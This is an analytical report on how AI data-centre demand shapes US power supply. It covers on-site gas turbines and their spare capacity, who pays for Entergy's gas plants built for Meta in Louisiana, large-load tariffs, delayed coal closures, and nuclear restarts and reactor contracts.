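### Why developers want their own plants

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power. The IEA estimates that a 1 GW data centre running on its own turbines would pay $180 to $220 per MWh if each turbine were available 85% of the time. At an average load of 70%, the data centre would use about 6.1 million MWh a year, so generating its own power would cost $740 million to $980 million more per year than buying it at $60 per MWh.

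Developers accept this because the computers earn so much. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud business brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a one-gigawatt site six months earlier adds $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue. The profit is smaller because servers are expensive, but the gain from opening early is still large enough to make the price of electricity a secondary concern. Developers can usually build a data centre in one to two years, while a grid connection can take much longer. They also often have to post large deposits or sign take-or-pay contracts before a utility will build for them, according to SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the study by Pandey and colleagues.

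In Europe, on-site gas power would cost $190 to $300 per MWh at 2025 gas prices, compared with an average of $150 for industrial customers on the grid. This is a large part of why almost all of these plants are in the United States.

The IEA doubts that on-site power is always faster than a grid connection. A developer who joins the turbine queue today, and then needs an air permit and a pipeline, could wait longer than for the grid.

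### Why a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines

Turbines break down and need maintenance. The IEA says a gas turbine is typically available 85% to 95% of the year, while a grid in an advanced economy rarely falls below 99.9% because thousands of plants back each other up. A data centre without a grid connection has to provide its own backup.

Suppose the data centre needs ten 100 MW turbines running, each turbine is available 90% of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that at least ten are working at any moment depends on how many the owner has installed.

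| Turbines installed | Extra capacity | Time with full power | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 34.9% | about 5,700 |
| 13 | 30% | 96.6% | about 300 |
| 15 | 50% | 99.78% | about 20 |
| 16 | 60% | 99.95% | about 4 |

Sixteen turbines give roughly the reliability of the American grid, which Pandey and colleagues put at 99.93%. If each turbine were available 95% of the time, fourteen would be enough. The IEA's modelling gives a range of 30% to 70% for spare capacity. Smaller units need less of it because losing one matters less. But the calculation fails if all the turbines depend on one gas pipeline, since an interruption would stop them all.

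Only part of the apparent excess capacity is for reliability. In Shackelford County, Texas, a data centre with 1.4 GW of computing equipment will have 2.3 GW of gas engines, 64% more. Most of the difference covers cooling and other equipment on the hottest days, and 10% to 17% is spare.

Spare capacity also affects committed emissions. The large data centres that the Electric Power Research Institute examined used an average of 75% of their connected capacity. At that level of use, if a plant has 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's peak load and sells nothing to the grid, its capacity factor will be about 44% to 58%. Assuming that the plant runs at full capacity around the clock would therefore substantially overstate its emissions.

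### Engines, small turbines and fuel cells

Developers tend to buy whatever they can get soonest. The pipeline company Williams is building a gas plant for Meta in Ohio with 30 machines of four different models, totalling 306 MW for a 200 MW load. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes generators strapped to semitrucks and turbines designed for cruise ships.

The options differ in how easily an owner could move them elsewhere. Most of the figures below come from Pandey and colleagues, and the cost range for the combined-cycle plant is a recent one from Lazard.

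| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Time to install | Moving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 2–4 weeks | Some fit on two truck trailers |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | Weeks for small units | Ordinary trucks for small units |
| Gas engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | Up to 10 months for larger units | Small units come in containers |
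| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks | Modules on concrete pads |
| Large combined-cycle plant | Hundreds of MW | $2,400–2,600 | 24–30 months | Turbine cores of 300–500 tons need barges or special rail cars |

A large combined-cycle plant is the most efficient option and by far the hardest to move. It can turn more than 60% of the energy in its gas into electricity, while the IEA assumes 40% for turbines at data centres. Engines lose less efficiency than turbines at part load, which suits a site with a lot of spare capacity. Fuel cells produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning the gas. They are nearly as fuel-efficient as a combined-cycle plant and emit very little local air pollution, which makes permits easier to get, but their cell stacks need replacing every five or six years. An owner who expects to leave after ten years could stop replacing the stacks.

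Small turbines already have a second-hand market, and buying a used or refurbished industrial turbine can cut the wait to less than a year. xAI rented its first turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which owns a fleet of them. Resale and rental make stranding less likely, since a company that can sell or return its turbines loses little when a data centre closes. They do much less to limit emissions, because a turbine moved from one campus will probably burn gas at the next, and may do so less efficiently than the grid plant it displaces.

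### Do "bridge" plants go away?

Many developers describe on-site gas as a bridge to power a data centre until its grid connection arrives. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) says most don't intend their plants to replace the grid. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* identifies 59 data centres, with about 90 GW of announced capacity, that plan to build their own power. Some aim to avoid the grid, while others plan to connect later.

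The best-known case is xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the IEA, it started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries came online. But xAI expanded its generator fleet overall. Cleanview counts 1.5 GW of generators across the company's two sites near Memphis, with nearly 60 turbines in place and foundations laid for many more.

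Elsewhere developers mostly plan to keep the plants as backup. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe installed ten turbines with 360 MW of capacity for a campus that OpenAI uses. Neither Abilene nor Memphis had the diesel generators that data centres normally keep for emergencies, which made both cheaper to build. The turbines are supposed to provide emergency power once the grid connects, so removing them would mean buying replacements. At some sites, small turbines run the data centre until a large combined-cycle plant opens next door, rather than until the grid connects, and then serve as the plant's backup.

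Backup turbines may also run more than their owners planned. At 40% efficiency, with gas at $4 per MMBtu, a turbine burns about $34 of gas for each MWh and needs perhaps $3 of upkeep. Grid power at $60 per MWh is much more expensive, so the owner of a turbine that is already paid for could save money by running it. Utilities keep existing gas plants open for the same reason. The savings are smaller for a data centre that owes its utility a minimum payment however little power it buys. A data centre that rents its turbines can return them and stop paying rent, and air permits can limit running hours. Whether a bridge plant shuts down probably depends more on these contracts and permits than on whether its developer described it as temporary.

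### GW Ranch and Pike County

Pacifico Energy, with backing from Amazon, proposes to build GW Ranch, a 7.65 GW gas plant and a data centre campus with no grid connection, in Pecos County, West Texas. The plant received the largest air pollution permit in the country this year, according to *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026).

The permit covers far more than Pacifico is about to build. Industrial Info Resources describes a first phase of 1,300 MW, with 21 Siemens turbines of 62 MW each and a 500 MW battery, due for completion in 2028. Global Energy Monitor's pipeline includes the full 7.65 GW plant, of which this phase is 17%. Pacifico could abandon the later phases quite cheaply, apart from the cost of any turbines it has reserved for them.

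The first phase carries more risk, because Pacifico is building the power plant before the first data centre building. The plant has no grid connection, so its owner cannot sell the electricity to anyone else if the campus fails. The owner's best protection is being able to sell the plant's 21 fairly small turbines one at a time, provided that other data centre developers aren't trying to do the same.

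The project in Pike County, Ohio, is larger and its financing is more complicated. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing a data centre there with 8 GW of computing equipment on federal land, with OpenAI as the tenant. The site will have 9.2 GW of gas generation, which SB Energy will operate and the US government will own, according to Latitude Media (2026). Japan is providing $33.3 billion of the funding under a trade and investment agreement. If all of that went on the gas plant, the plant would cost about $3,600 per kilowatt, well above Lazard's recent quotes, so the money may also cover other things.

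The plant has only 15% more capacity than the computing equipment, before counting any cooling. That is well below the IEA's 30% to 70%, so the campus will presumably need the grid or another supply if it ever runs at full load. A grid connection would also give the plant other customers.

Nvidia, which will supply the chips, and OpenAI both own stakes in SB Energy, and Nvidia is guaranteeing up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease the data centre. A fall in demand for AI would therefore hit the tenant, its guarantor and the developer at the same time. The government aims to finish the environmental review in seven months, which would speed up the project but could leave it vulnerable if a later administration is less friendly to gas.

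If the plant failed under private ownership, its owner could go bankrupt, and a buyer would run it only if it covered its running costs. The federal government, as owner, can keep a loss-making plant open for as long as Congress pays for it. This is the exception Auth and colleagues described, in which lock-in and stranding occur together. The government could also close the plant without compensating a private owner, though it would have to write off its own investment and deal with whatever it had promised Japan and SB Energy.

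## Utility gas plants, delayed coal closures and who pays for them

If a privately owned gas plant loses its data centre customer, its investors lose money. A regulated utility, by contrast, recovers the cost of its plants from all its customers over decades, so households and other businesses may have to pay for plants built to supply a data centre.

### How a utility earns money from a plant

In much of the United States, including most of the South, a single utility owns the power plants and has a monopoly in its area, and a state commission sets its prices. The commission starts from the amount the utility needs to collect each year:

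revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × rate base

The rate base is the money the utility has invested and not yet recovered. Customers repay it gradually through depreciation charges, and they pay lenders and shareholders an allowed return on the remaining balance.

Suppose a utility spends $3.2 billion on gas plants and depreciates them evenly over 30 years. Customers pay back $107 million a year, plus a return on the money invested. If half the money is debt at 5% and half is shareholders' money earning 9.7%, the return averages 7.35%, or $235 million in the first year, of which shareholders receive $155 million. Utilities generally pass fuel costs on to customers without adding a profit.

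A utility therefore earns more when it builds more, but it usually earns nothing extra if it buys power from someone else's plant or pays a data centre to use less at peak hours. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated company will use more capital than it needs if its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital. Commissions try to limit this by requiring competitive bids and checking afterwards whether the spending was prudent.

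The same formula makes early closure expensive. After 15 years, customers in the example still owe $1.6 billion. The commission can make customers keep paying, make shareholders write off the debt, or let the utility refinance it with cheaper bonds. Commissions are reluctant to impose write-offs on plants they approved themselves. In New Orleans, Entergy will keep charging customers until July 2031 for electric and gas meters it has already retired.

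Customers owe the $1.6 billion whether or not the plants close. If the plants do close, customers pay for them and their replacements at the same time, which is hard for an elected commissioner to defend.

### Entergy's first three plants for Meta

Meta is building a data centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, in rural northern Louisiana. In August 2025, state regulators approved three combined-cycle gas plants of 754 MW each to supply it (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, will own the plants. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, put their cost at $3.2 billion.

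Meta's contract lasts 15 years, while gas plants often run for 30 or 40. Under the approval terms in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), Meta pays a minimum monthly charge, which Entergy later adjusts to match actual costs, and owes a fee if it leaves early. But the plants count as system resources for all customers, and Entergy is entitled to a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spends on them. The commission's staff signed the settlement but declined to endorse Entergy's contract with Meta.

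If Entergy depreciates the plants over 30 years, $1.6 billion will remain unpaid when the contract ends. Unless Meta renews, other customers would owe that sum plus about $0.9 billion in returns over the following 15 years. They also help pay for a $550 million transmission line that Entergy says it would not need without Meta, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center*.

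Entergy sees the remaining years as a benefit. One of its officials told BIZ Magazine that if Meta left, customers would have "a gift paid for by Meta", because the plants could replace old ones due to retire around 2041. Before the Meta deal, Entergy planned to add four gas units between 2041 and 2044. The inherited plants would cost $1.6 billion, or about $700 per kilowatt, compared with recent quotes of $2,400 or more for new ones. The argument is reasonable if Louisiana still wants gas plants in 2041. If it doesn't, any alternative will have to compete with plants that are already running and half paid for.

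### Seven more plants

In March 2026, Entergy asked to build seven more plants for an expansion of the campus. Burgess (2026), a consultant testifying for two groups that oppose the plan, estimates that the whole request would cost about $16 billion, including batteries and transmission lines. Arbaje, an analyst at one of those groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes in *Meta hides data center info* how much of that cost customers could end up paying.

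| | First agreement | Second agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3 (2,262 MW) | 7 (5,278 MW) |
| Estimated cost at application | $3.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | about $1,410 | about $2,450 |
| Meta's contract | 15 years | 20 years, from 2028 |
| Depreciation period | 30 years (assumed) | 20 years for four plants, 32 for three |
| Unpaid when the contract ends | about $1.6 billion | about $3.4 billion |
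| Status in early December 2026 | Approved | Vote due on 16 December |

The second contract fits the plants better. Customers and Meta will have paid off about 90% of the four Richland Parish plants by 2048. Most of the remaining debt, roughly $2.7 billion, would be on the three plants in Pointe Coupee Parish. Spreading their cost over 32 years instead of 20 cuts the yearly depreciation that Meta pays from about $290 million to $181 million, but leaves a larger balance for the customers who remain in 2048. Burgess wants regulators to cap the amount other customers could owe then at $2 billion, which he describes as an equal split with shareholders.

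Entergy expects the deal to help other customers. Over 20 years, it projects $30.4 billion in benefits against $28.5 billion in costs, both in 2026 dollars. The difference is almost $2 billion if Meta renews and $991 million if it doesn't. The $991 million is only 3.5% of the costs, and Entergy didn't test what would happen if its assumptions were wrong. When it corrected a spreadsheet error in June, the estimated benefit changed by about 100%, according to Burgess.

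Cost overruns are likely. Entergy priced five of the seven plants on early estimates and allowed only about 5% for contingencies. By May 2026, the forecast for the first project, including its transmission, had already risen from $3.956 billion to $4.421 billion. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in November that one of the first three plants was over its original budget. But Entergy plans to adjust Meta's payments to actual costs around 2035, which would protect other customers from most of the overrun as long as Meta remained a customer.

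Other customers have less protection if Meta leaves early. Meta would owe a termination fee, but Entergy could ask to keep some of the plants as "retained generators", which the fee would not cover. Entergy would have a reason to ask, because the plants would stay in its rate base and keep earning a return. Burgess says regulators have set no clear test for such requests. He recommends that other customers pay nothing towards a retained plant until the original 20 years are over.

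A guarantee from Meta and insurance against default also back the contract. The insurance would initially last only three to five years, and Burgess wants Meta to post collateral worth at least half of the unpaid balance. Default seems unlikely soon, given Meta's annual revenue of about $215 billion, but the guarantee has to hold until 2048.

Fuel poses a smaller risk to other customers. Entergy recovers the costs of fuel, major maintenance and pipeline reservations through a charge to all customers based on their use, and Meta's minimum payment doesn't cover this charge. Bloomberg's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025) describes a 20-year contract to ship 250,000 MMBtu of gas a day, enough to run about two of the 754 MW plants at full output. If Meta used less electricity than planned, other customers would pay a larger share of the cost of reserving the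 pipeline.

### What Louisiana's regulators have decided since

In December 2025 the commission created a fast track for projects like this, the Lightning Initiative, which lets utilities skip competitive bidding. Entergy is using it for all seven plants. The company considered fewer, larger units and an all-gas plan without renewables, but it didn't model a smaller gas buildout combined with more storage and flexible demand. Arbaje says Entergy dropped the idea of Meta reducing its electricity use at peak hours because Meta wasn't interested.

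Opponents then tried to find out how much power Meta needs. A commission judge ordered Meta to hand over evidence on its electricity demand and the jobs it would create, but in August the commissioners voted 3–1 to reject the order (McEwen 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). Commissioner Davante Lewis, who supported the order, complained that the commission kept finding exceptions to its rules that favoured Entergy and Meta (Louisiana Public Service Commission 2026, transcript). Entergy has based its case on a single demand forecast from Meta, so the decision leaves regulators with little to check that forecast against.

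The commission also declined to investigate Meta's financing, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. In October 2025, Meta put the first campus into a joint venture owned mostly by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl, and it now leases the buildings for an initial four-year term. Leaving would still be costly because Meta's electricity contract runs for 15 years, but the company has less invested in the site than an owner would.

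Opponents have asked a judge to stop the December vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). Meta says it has worked with Entergy so that other customers don't pay its costs (Fortune, 2026).

### Large-load tariffs

Elsewhere, regulators have written large-load tariffs, which set standard terms for very large customers instead of having each contract negotiated separately. A typical tariff sets a minimum contract length and a minimum payment, requires collateral and charges a fee for leaving early. Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark*, a study of data centres in Mississippi, recommends all of these, along with public reporting and rules that assign costs directly to the customers who cause them.

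One of the best-known examples is in Ohio, where the utility commission approved a tariff in July 2025 for new data centres above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory. They have to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year start-up period. Developers also have to show that they can afford these payments, and they owe a fee if they cancel.

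After the tariff took effect, data centre requests fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. Many of the earlier requests came from developers who didn't control a site, so much of the drop was probably speculative demand. Removing that demand may be the tariff's most useful effect, because a utility that plans for projects that never open will build too much, even if its contracts protect it well.

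AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own power plants, so the tariff's minimum payments mainly protect other customers from paying for unused lines and substations. They don't stop a data centre from raising the market price of power for everyone else, and their twelve-year term is much shorter than the life of the equipment.

Another approach is to keep the plants out of the utility's rate base. In Indiana, NiSource, which owns the utility NIPSCO, set up an affiliate called GenCo to build and own plants for very large customers. Regulators approved the structure in September 2025, and Amazon became the first customer two months later. GenCo plans two large gas plants and a battery for Amazon. It sells the power to NIPSCO, which resells it to Amazon under a special contract. NiSource expects the deal to save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

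Under this structure, NiSource's shareholders take the risk that the plants will be worth little after Amazon's contract ends, and NIPSCO's customers would not inherit an unpaid balance. But NIPSCO has contracts with both Amazon and GenCo, so its customers are protected only if Amazon's obligations cover everything NIPSCO owes GenCo. A large loss at GenCo could also raise borrowing costs for the whole group. If the plants lost their customer, NiSource would have an incentive to sell them to NIPSCO, so regulators would need to be willing to block the sale.

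### Why old coal plants are staying open

Expected demand from data centres is also leading utilities to keep open plants they had planned to close. In 2022, Georgia Power wanted to close two of the four coal units at Plant Bowen, one of the country's largest coal plants, by the end of 2027 and the other two by 2035. Its 2025 plan, which state regulators approved that July, instead keeps all four units running until at least the mid-2030s. The company expected demand to grow by about 8.2 GW over six years, mostly because of data centres. A monopoly utility can keep a plant open based on a forecast like this, and customers pay for the upkeep even if demand doesn't grow as expected.

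Many plants in PJM belong to private companies that sell into a market, so their owners respond to prices. PJM pays owners for promising to have their plants available, at a price set by auction. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26 and $329.17 for 2026–27. A plant with 1 GW of qualifying capacity would earn about $11 million a year at the 2024–25 price and $120 million at the 2026–27 price. The lower sum wouldn't cover a large coal plant's staff and maintenance, but the higher one can make the plant worth keeping open.

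PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63%, of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to existing and expected data centres. Households and businesses across the region pay this cost through their bills, including those whose utility serves no large data centre.

Some coal closures in PJM would have been delayed even without AI. The owner of Brandon Shores, a coal plant near Baltimore, wanted to close it in 2025, but PJM found that the local grid needed it until new transmission lines were ready. Customers are now paying about $145 million a year to keep it available until 2029. Better transmission planning could have avoided most of this cost.

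Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also used emergency powers to stop at least half a dozen coal plants from closing. The first was J.H. Campbell in Michigan, which Consumers Energy had planned to close in May 2025. Running the plant cost Consumers a net $80 million in roughly the first four months, and federal regulators let the company recover the money from customers across much of the Midwest.

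### How much of the coal rebound is due to data centres?

US coal plants generated 13% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and carbon emissions from the power sector rose by 4%. Bittle reports in *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* that the government's analysis attributed the increase partly to data centres, and that gas had also become more expensive relative to coal.

The federal orders account for very little of the extra generation. Campbell produced less electricity in each of the last three quarters Bittle examined than in the same quarter a year earlier, and the other plants under orders are also running less. The orders keep these plants available at customers' expense, but cheaper plants usually run first.

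Gas prices probably explain more. The main US benchmark rose from an average of about $2.20 per MMBtu in 2024 to $3.50 in 2025. This raised the fuel cost of an efficient gas plant from about $15 to $24 per MWh, which is close to the fuel cost of many coal plants. Gas plants generated less electricity in 2025 even though total demand rose, which is hard to explain unless utilities were switching from gas to coal.

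Data centres cannot account for all of the increase in US coal generation, which rose by about 85 TWh, because their electricity use rose by only about 70 TWh worldwide. If half of that growth was in the United States, data centres would explain about 40% of the coal increase if coal supplied all of their additional electricity, and less than 10% if coal supplied only its average share of US electricity. The true figure is probably in between, and it varies by region. Coal generation almost doubled in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

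Gas prices can fall within months, but a utility that expects several gigawatts of new demand has a reason to keep a coal plant open for a decade. In Georgia, forecast data centre demand seems to be the main reason for delayed coal closures.

### Can data centres lower other customers' bills?

A large customer can reduce other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and sells 40 TWh, or $50 of fixed costs per MWh. A 1 GW data centre running at 80% of capacity buys another 7 TWh a year and, at that rate, contributes $350 million. If serving it adds less than $350 million a year in fixed costs, everyone else's share falls.

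At $2,450 per kilowatt, 1 GW of new gas plants would add about $262 million to costs in the first year, so other customers would gain $88 million before counting transmission and spare capacity. If the data centre ran at 60% instead, its contribution would fall to about $263 million and the gain would disappear. This is why Burgess objects to Entergy using a single, very high estimate of how steadily Meta will use power. Minimum payments help only if they cover the full cost of the new equipment.

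Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But many utilities had spare capacity in those years. They now need new plants, which cost much more than the old ones.

A study for Virginia's legislature found that data centres there were paying their full cost of service. It also estimated that future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to the generation and transmission costs of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Both findings can be true because data centres can pay their fair share of the system's costs while their demand raises those costs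 for other customers too.

### If AI demand disappoints

The AI buildout is usually compared with the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. American telecom companies increased their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed. Internet traffic kept growing, and the fibre laid during the boom became part of the later internet. Marciniak cites research suggesting that the overbuilding was smaller than it first appeared, because carriers often leased or swapped capacity on the same routes.

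The comparison with fibre is less reassuring for regulated power plants. When a telecom company went bankrupt, its investors took the loss, and a buyer could acquire the network cheaply and charge low prices. A utility's customers normally keep paying for its investment through their rates until it is recovered. Fibre also costs little to maintain, while a gas plant has fuel costs and emits carbon dioxide whenever it runs.

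Today's largest AI companies are much more profitable than most of the telecom companies were. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, conclude that the big cloud companies have solid revenue and that speculative data centre projects are among the weaker parts of the boom. A utility with Meta or Amazon as its customer is therefore safer than one relying on a developer that has yet to find a tenant. But a profitable company can still decide it needs less power. In July 2026, Meta was reported to be planning a business to sell its spare computing capacity. Burgess takes this as a sign that Meta's own needs may be lower than expected, although the sales could also help Meta keep the campus full.

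If Meta left, Entergy could sell the surplus electricity, retire older plants or look for another data centre. It had 7 to 12 GW of potential data centre customers in late 2025, according to Utility Dive. Those options would be good if Meta alone had changed its plans, but in a general slump the other prospects would disappear and neighbouring utilities would also be trying to sell surplus power. Entergy Louisiana has about 1.1 million customers, so the $3.4 billion left in 2048 would come to roughly $3,100 each if regulators divided it equally, although industrial customers would probably bear much of it.

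Coal plants in PJM would be easier to close. Their owners have recovered most of the original investment, and if capacity prices fell back to their 2024–25 level, a 1 GW plant would lose more than $100 million a year in revenue. Georgia Power's customers would benefit more slowly, because the company would first have to revise its plan, and any money it had spent on keeping Bowen open would already be in its rate base.

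## Nuclear restarts and long-term reactor contracts

Data centre demand is also helping to bring back closed nuclear plants. Owners now plan to restart three American reactors that shut between 2019 and 2022: Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Technology companies have also signed contracts of 17 to 20 years with the owners of reactors that never closed, and made agreements with developers of reactors that have not yet been built. Only some of these deals add to the supply of low-carbon electricity.

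### What a restart involves

When an American reactor closes for good, its owner certifies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant has stopped operating and that the fuel is out of the reactor. The owner keeps the licence but can no longer run the plant under it. No specific rule covers restarting a closed reactor. Corridor Business Journal's *Duane Arnold licensing bundle could be issued by January 2028* describes the NRC's solution, an exemption that cancels the certifications and amendments that restore the old operating rules, security plan and emergency plan. A lawyer for the Sierra Club's Iowa chapter objects that this is a workaround, because neither the law nor the NRC's rules explicitly allow restarts.

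Palisades is the furthest along. Its previous owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 and transferred it to Holtec to be dismantled. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, Holtec submitted its restart plan in early 2023 and received the main approvals in July 2025. The repairs took longer. In the plant's steam generators, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them. Inspectors found cracks in many of the tubes, and in October 2025 the NRC allowed Holtec to fit metal sleeves inside damaged tubes instead of plugging them. An NRC advisory committee still wants closer oversight during the first operating cycle because it is unclear how fast the cracks will grow.

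A restart also needs trained people. The NRC inspected Palisades' control-room simulator in March 2024, well before most of the repairs. Holtec later asked three times for exemptions from limits on working hours, which may mean qualified staff were scarce. Restart work continued in October 2026 despite findings about safety in the plant's work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*).

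Fuel loading at Palisades began in late August and stopped in September when a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Holtec had a machine built in two weeks to retrieve it. All 204 assemblies are now in place, and the plant has reached cold shutdown, with the reactor closed and its coolant below 93°C, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, bring the coolant up to operating temperature and pressure, start the nuclear reaction, connect to the grid and raise the power in stages.

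A restart takes three or four years, while a new nuclear plant typically takes 10 to 15 years from first planning to operation, according to *Beyond the Hype*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026). A closed plant already has its reactor vessel, containment building, cooling water and transmission lines. Restarting one can also be cheap. Constellation expects to spend about $1.6 billion to restart Crane, or $1,900 per kilowatt, which is less per kilowatt than recent quotes for a new combined-cycle gas plant.

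Few closed plants can be restarted, because contractors soon start cutting up equipment that would be very expensive to replace. Steve Comello of the EFI Foundation, a non-profit that supports low-carbon energy, told Connecticut Public (2025) that the possible sites could be counted on one hand. In New Energy World magazine, Dalrymple also expects two reactors at the Virgil C. Summer plant in South Carolina to be revived, but they are half-built and have never run, so finishing them would be a construction project rather than a restart.

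### The three restarts in late 2026

| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 805 MW | 835 MW | 615 MW |
| Closed | 2022 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Owner | Holtec | Constellation | NextEra |
| Federal loan | up to $1.5 billion | $1 billion | up to $1.9 billion |
| Main buyer | Rural electricity cooperatives | Microsoft, all output for 20 years | Google, most output for 25 years |
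| Current licence ends | March 2031 | April 2034 | February 2034 |
| Expected restart | No date from Holtec | 2027 | Early 2029 |

Palisades is about a year behind Holtec's target of late 2025, a delay that thesynthesisai's *The Reactivation* (2026) attributes to the cracked tubes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in October that he expected the plant to be running before 2027, but Holtec gave no date in its statement that week, according to EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright's Forecast* (2026).

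AI was not the original reason for the Palisades restart. Holtec proposed it before the hyperscalers began announcing nuclear deals in 2024, and no technology company is buying the power.

Constellation says Crane is ahead of schedule. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the NRC has finished its environmental review, but the agency still has to approve the exemption and licence amendments. Federal energy regulators have also let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

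Duane Arnold needs more rebuilding. A storm in August 2020 destroyed all twelve of its cooling towers (Inside Climate News, *Google Data Centers Will Bring Nuclear Power Back To Tornado Country*), and NextEra did not replace them because the plant was due to close within months. The federal loan could reach $3,100 per kilowatt (World Nuclear News, *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart*, 2026), so this restart will probably cost more per kilowatt than a new gas plant. The NRC plans to decide on the licence by January 2028.

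All three licences end long before the owners expect to close the plants. If Crane restarts in mid-2027, its current licence covers about seven years of a 20-year contract. At a financing cost of 7.7% and a capacity factor of 92%, recovering $1.6 billion over seven years would add about $45 per MWh to the cost of power, compared with about $24 over 20 years, before fuel and staff. Constellation intends to seek an extension to 2054, and the NRC has usually granted extensions. But a refusal, or a costly repair required as a condition of approval, would make a restart much less profitable.

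Together the three reactors would produce about 18 TWh a year, about a quarter of the growth in data centres' worldwide electricity use in 2025.

### When a contract adds clean power

Whether a contract adds clean power depends on what the reactor would have done without it. Suppose a company builds a data centre that uses 8 TWh a year and contracts for the whole output of a 1 GW reactor, which is about the same amount. Assume that the company would build the data centre anyway, and that gas plants emitting 0.36 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh cover any shortfall.

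| What the reactor would do without the contract | Extra gas power without the contract | Extra gas power with the contract | Carbon dioxide the contract avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 8 TWh | 8 TWh | None |
| Close | 16 TWh | 8 TWh | 2.9 Mt a year |
| Stay closed (a restart) | 8 TWh | 0 | 2.9 Mt a year |

In the first case, the contract only changes who can claim the reactor's output. The company can report that it runs on nuclear power, but the reactor's previous customers now rely on gas plants, and emissions are 2.9 Mt a year higher than before the data centre opened. If the company would not have built the data centre without the contract, the contract has increased emissions.

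A long-term contract's effect on clean supply depends partly on when the reactor would otherwise have closed. If a 20-year contract starts in 2027 and the reactor would have closed in 2035, the contract reassigns existing power for the first eight years and preserves clean supply for the remaining twelve.

Meta's 20-year deal for the 1,121 MW Clinton plant in Illinois probably belongs mostly in the second row. Pendleton and Schuessler report that Clinton was due to close in 2027 for financial reasons, and that the deal gave Constellation enough certainty to keep it open. Meta buys clean energy credits, which let it count Clinton's output towards its climate target, while the electricity continues to go to the regional market. But Clinton might have stayed open for some years without Meta, because rising demand also helps struggling reactors and a federal tax credit already supports them when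 electricity prices are low.

Amazon's deal for 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania looks much more like the first row. The owner, Talen, was already selling the power on the wholesale market and had announced no plan to close the plant. The contract, which runs to 2042, gives Talen a steadier income and makes it less dependent on the tax credit, so taxpayers may gain something. (Amazon first wanted to connect its data centre directly to the plant, but federal regulators rejected that arrangement.)

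Meta's deal with the power company Vistra covers 2,176 MW from reactors already running in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and 433 MW from uprates, which are equipment upgrades that let a reactor produce more power. AFP's *Meta partners with US nuclear companies to power AI data centers* (2026) reports Meta's statement that this deal and two others would add up to 6.6 GW of clean power by 2035. About a third of that is the existing 2,176 MW. Vistra also plans to extend the reactors' licences, but an extension adds supply only after the current licence ends, and only if Vistra would otherwise have let it lapse.

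Google's October 2026 contract with Constellation is a clearer case of new supply. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) describes a 20-year agreement to support uprates at 11 reactors in PJM. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* reports that the deal is worth $4.3 billion. If all of that went to the uprates, they would cost about $4,800 per kilowatt.

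| Contract | Buyer | Already running | Restarted or added |
|---|---|---|---|
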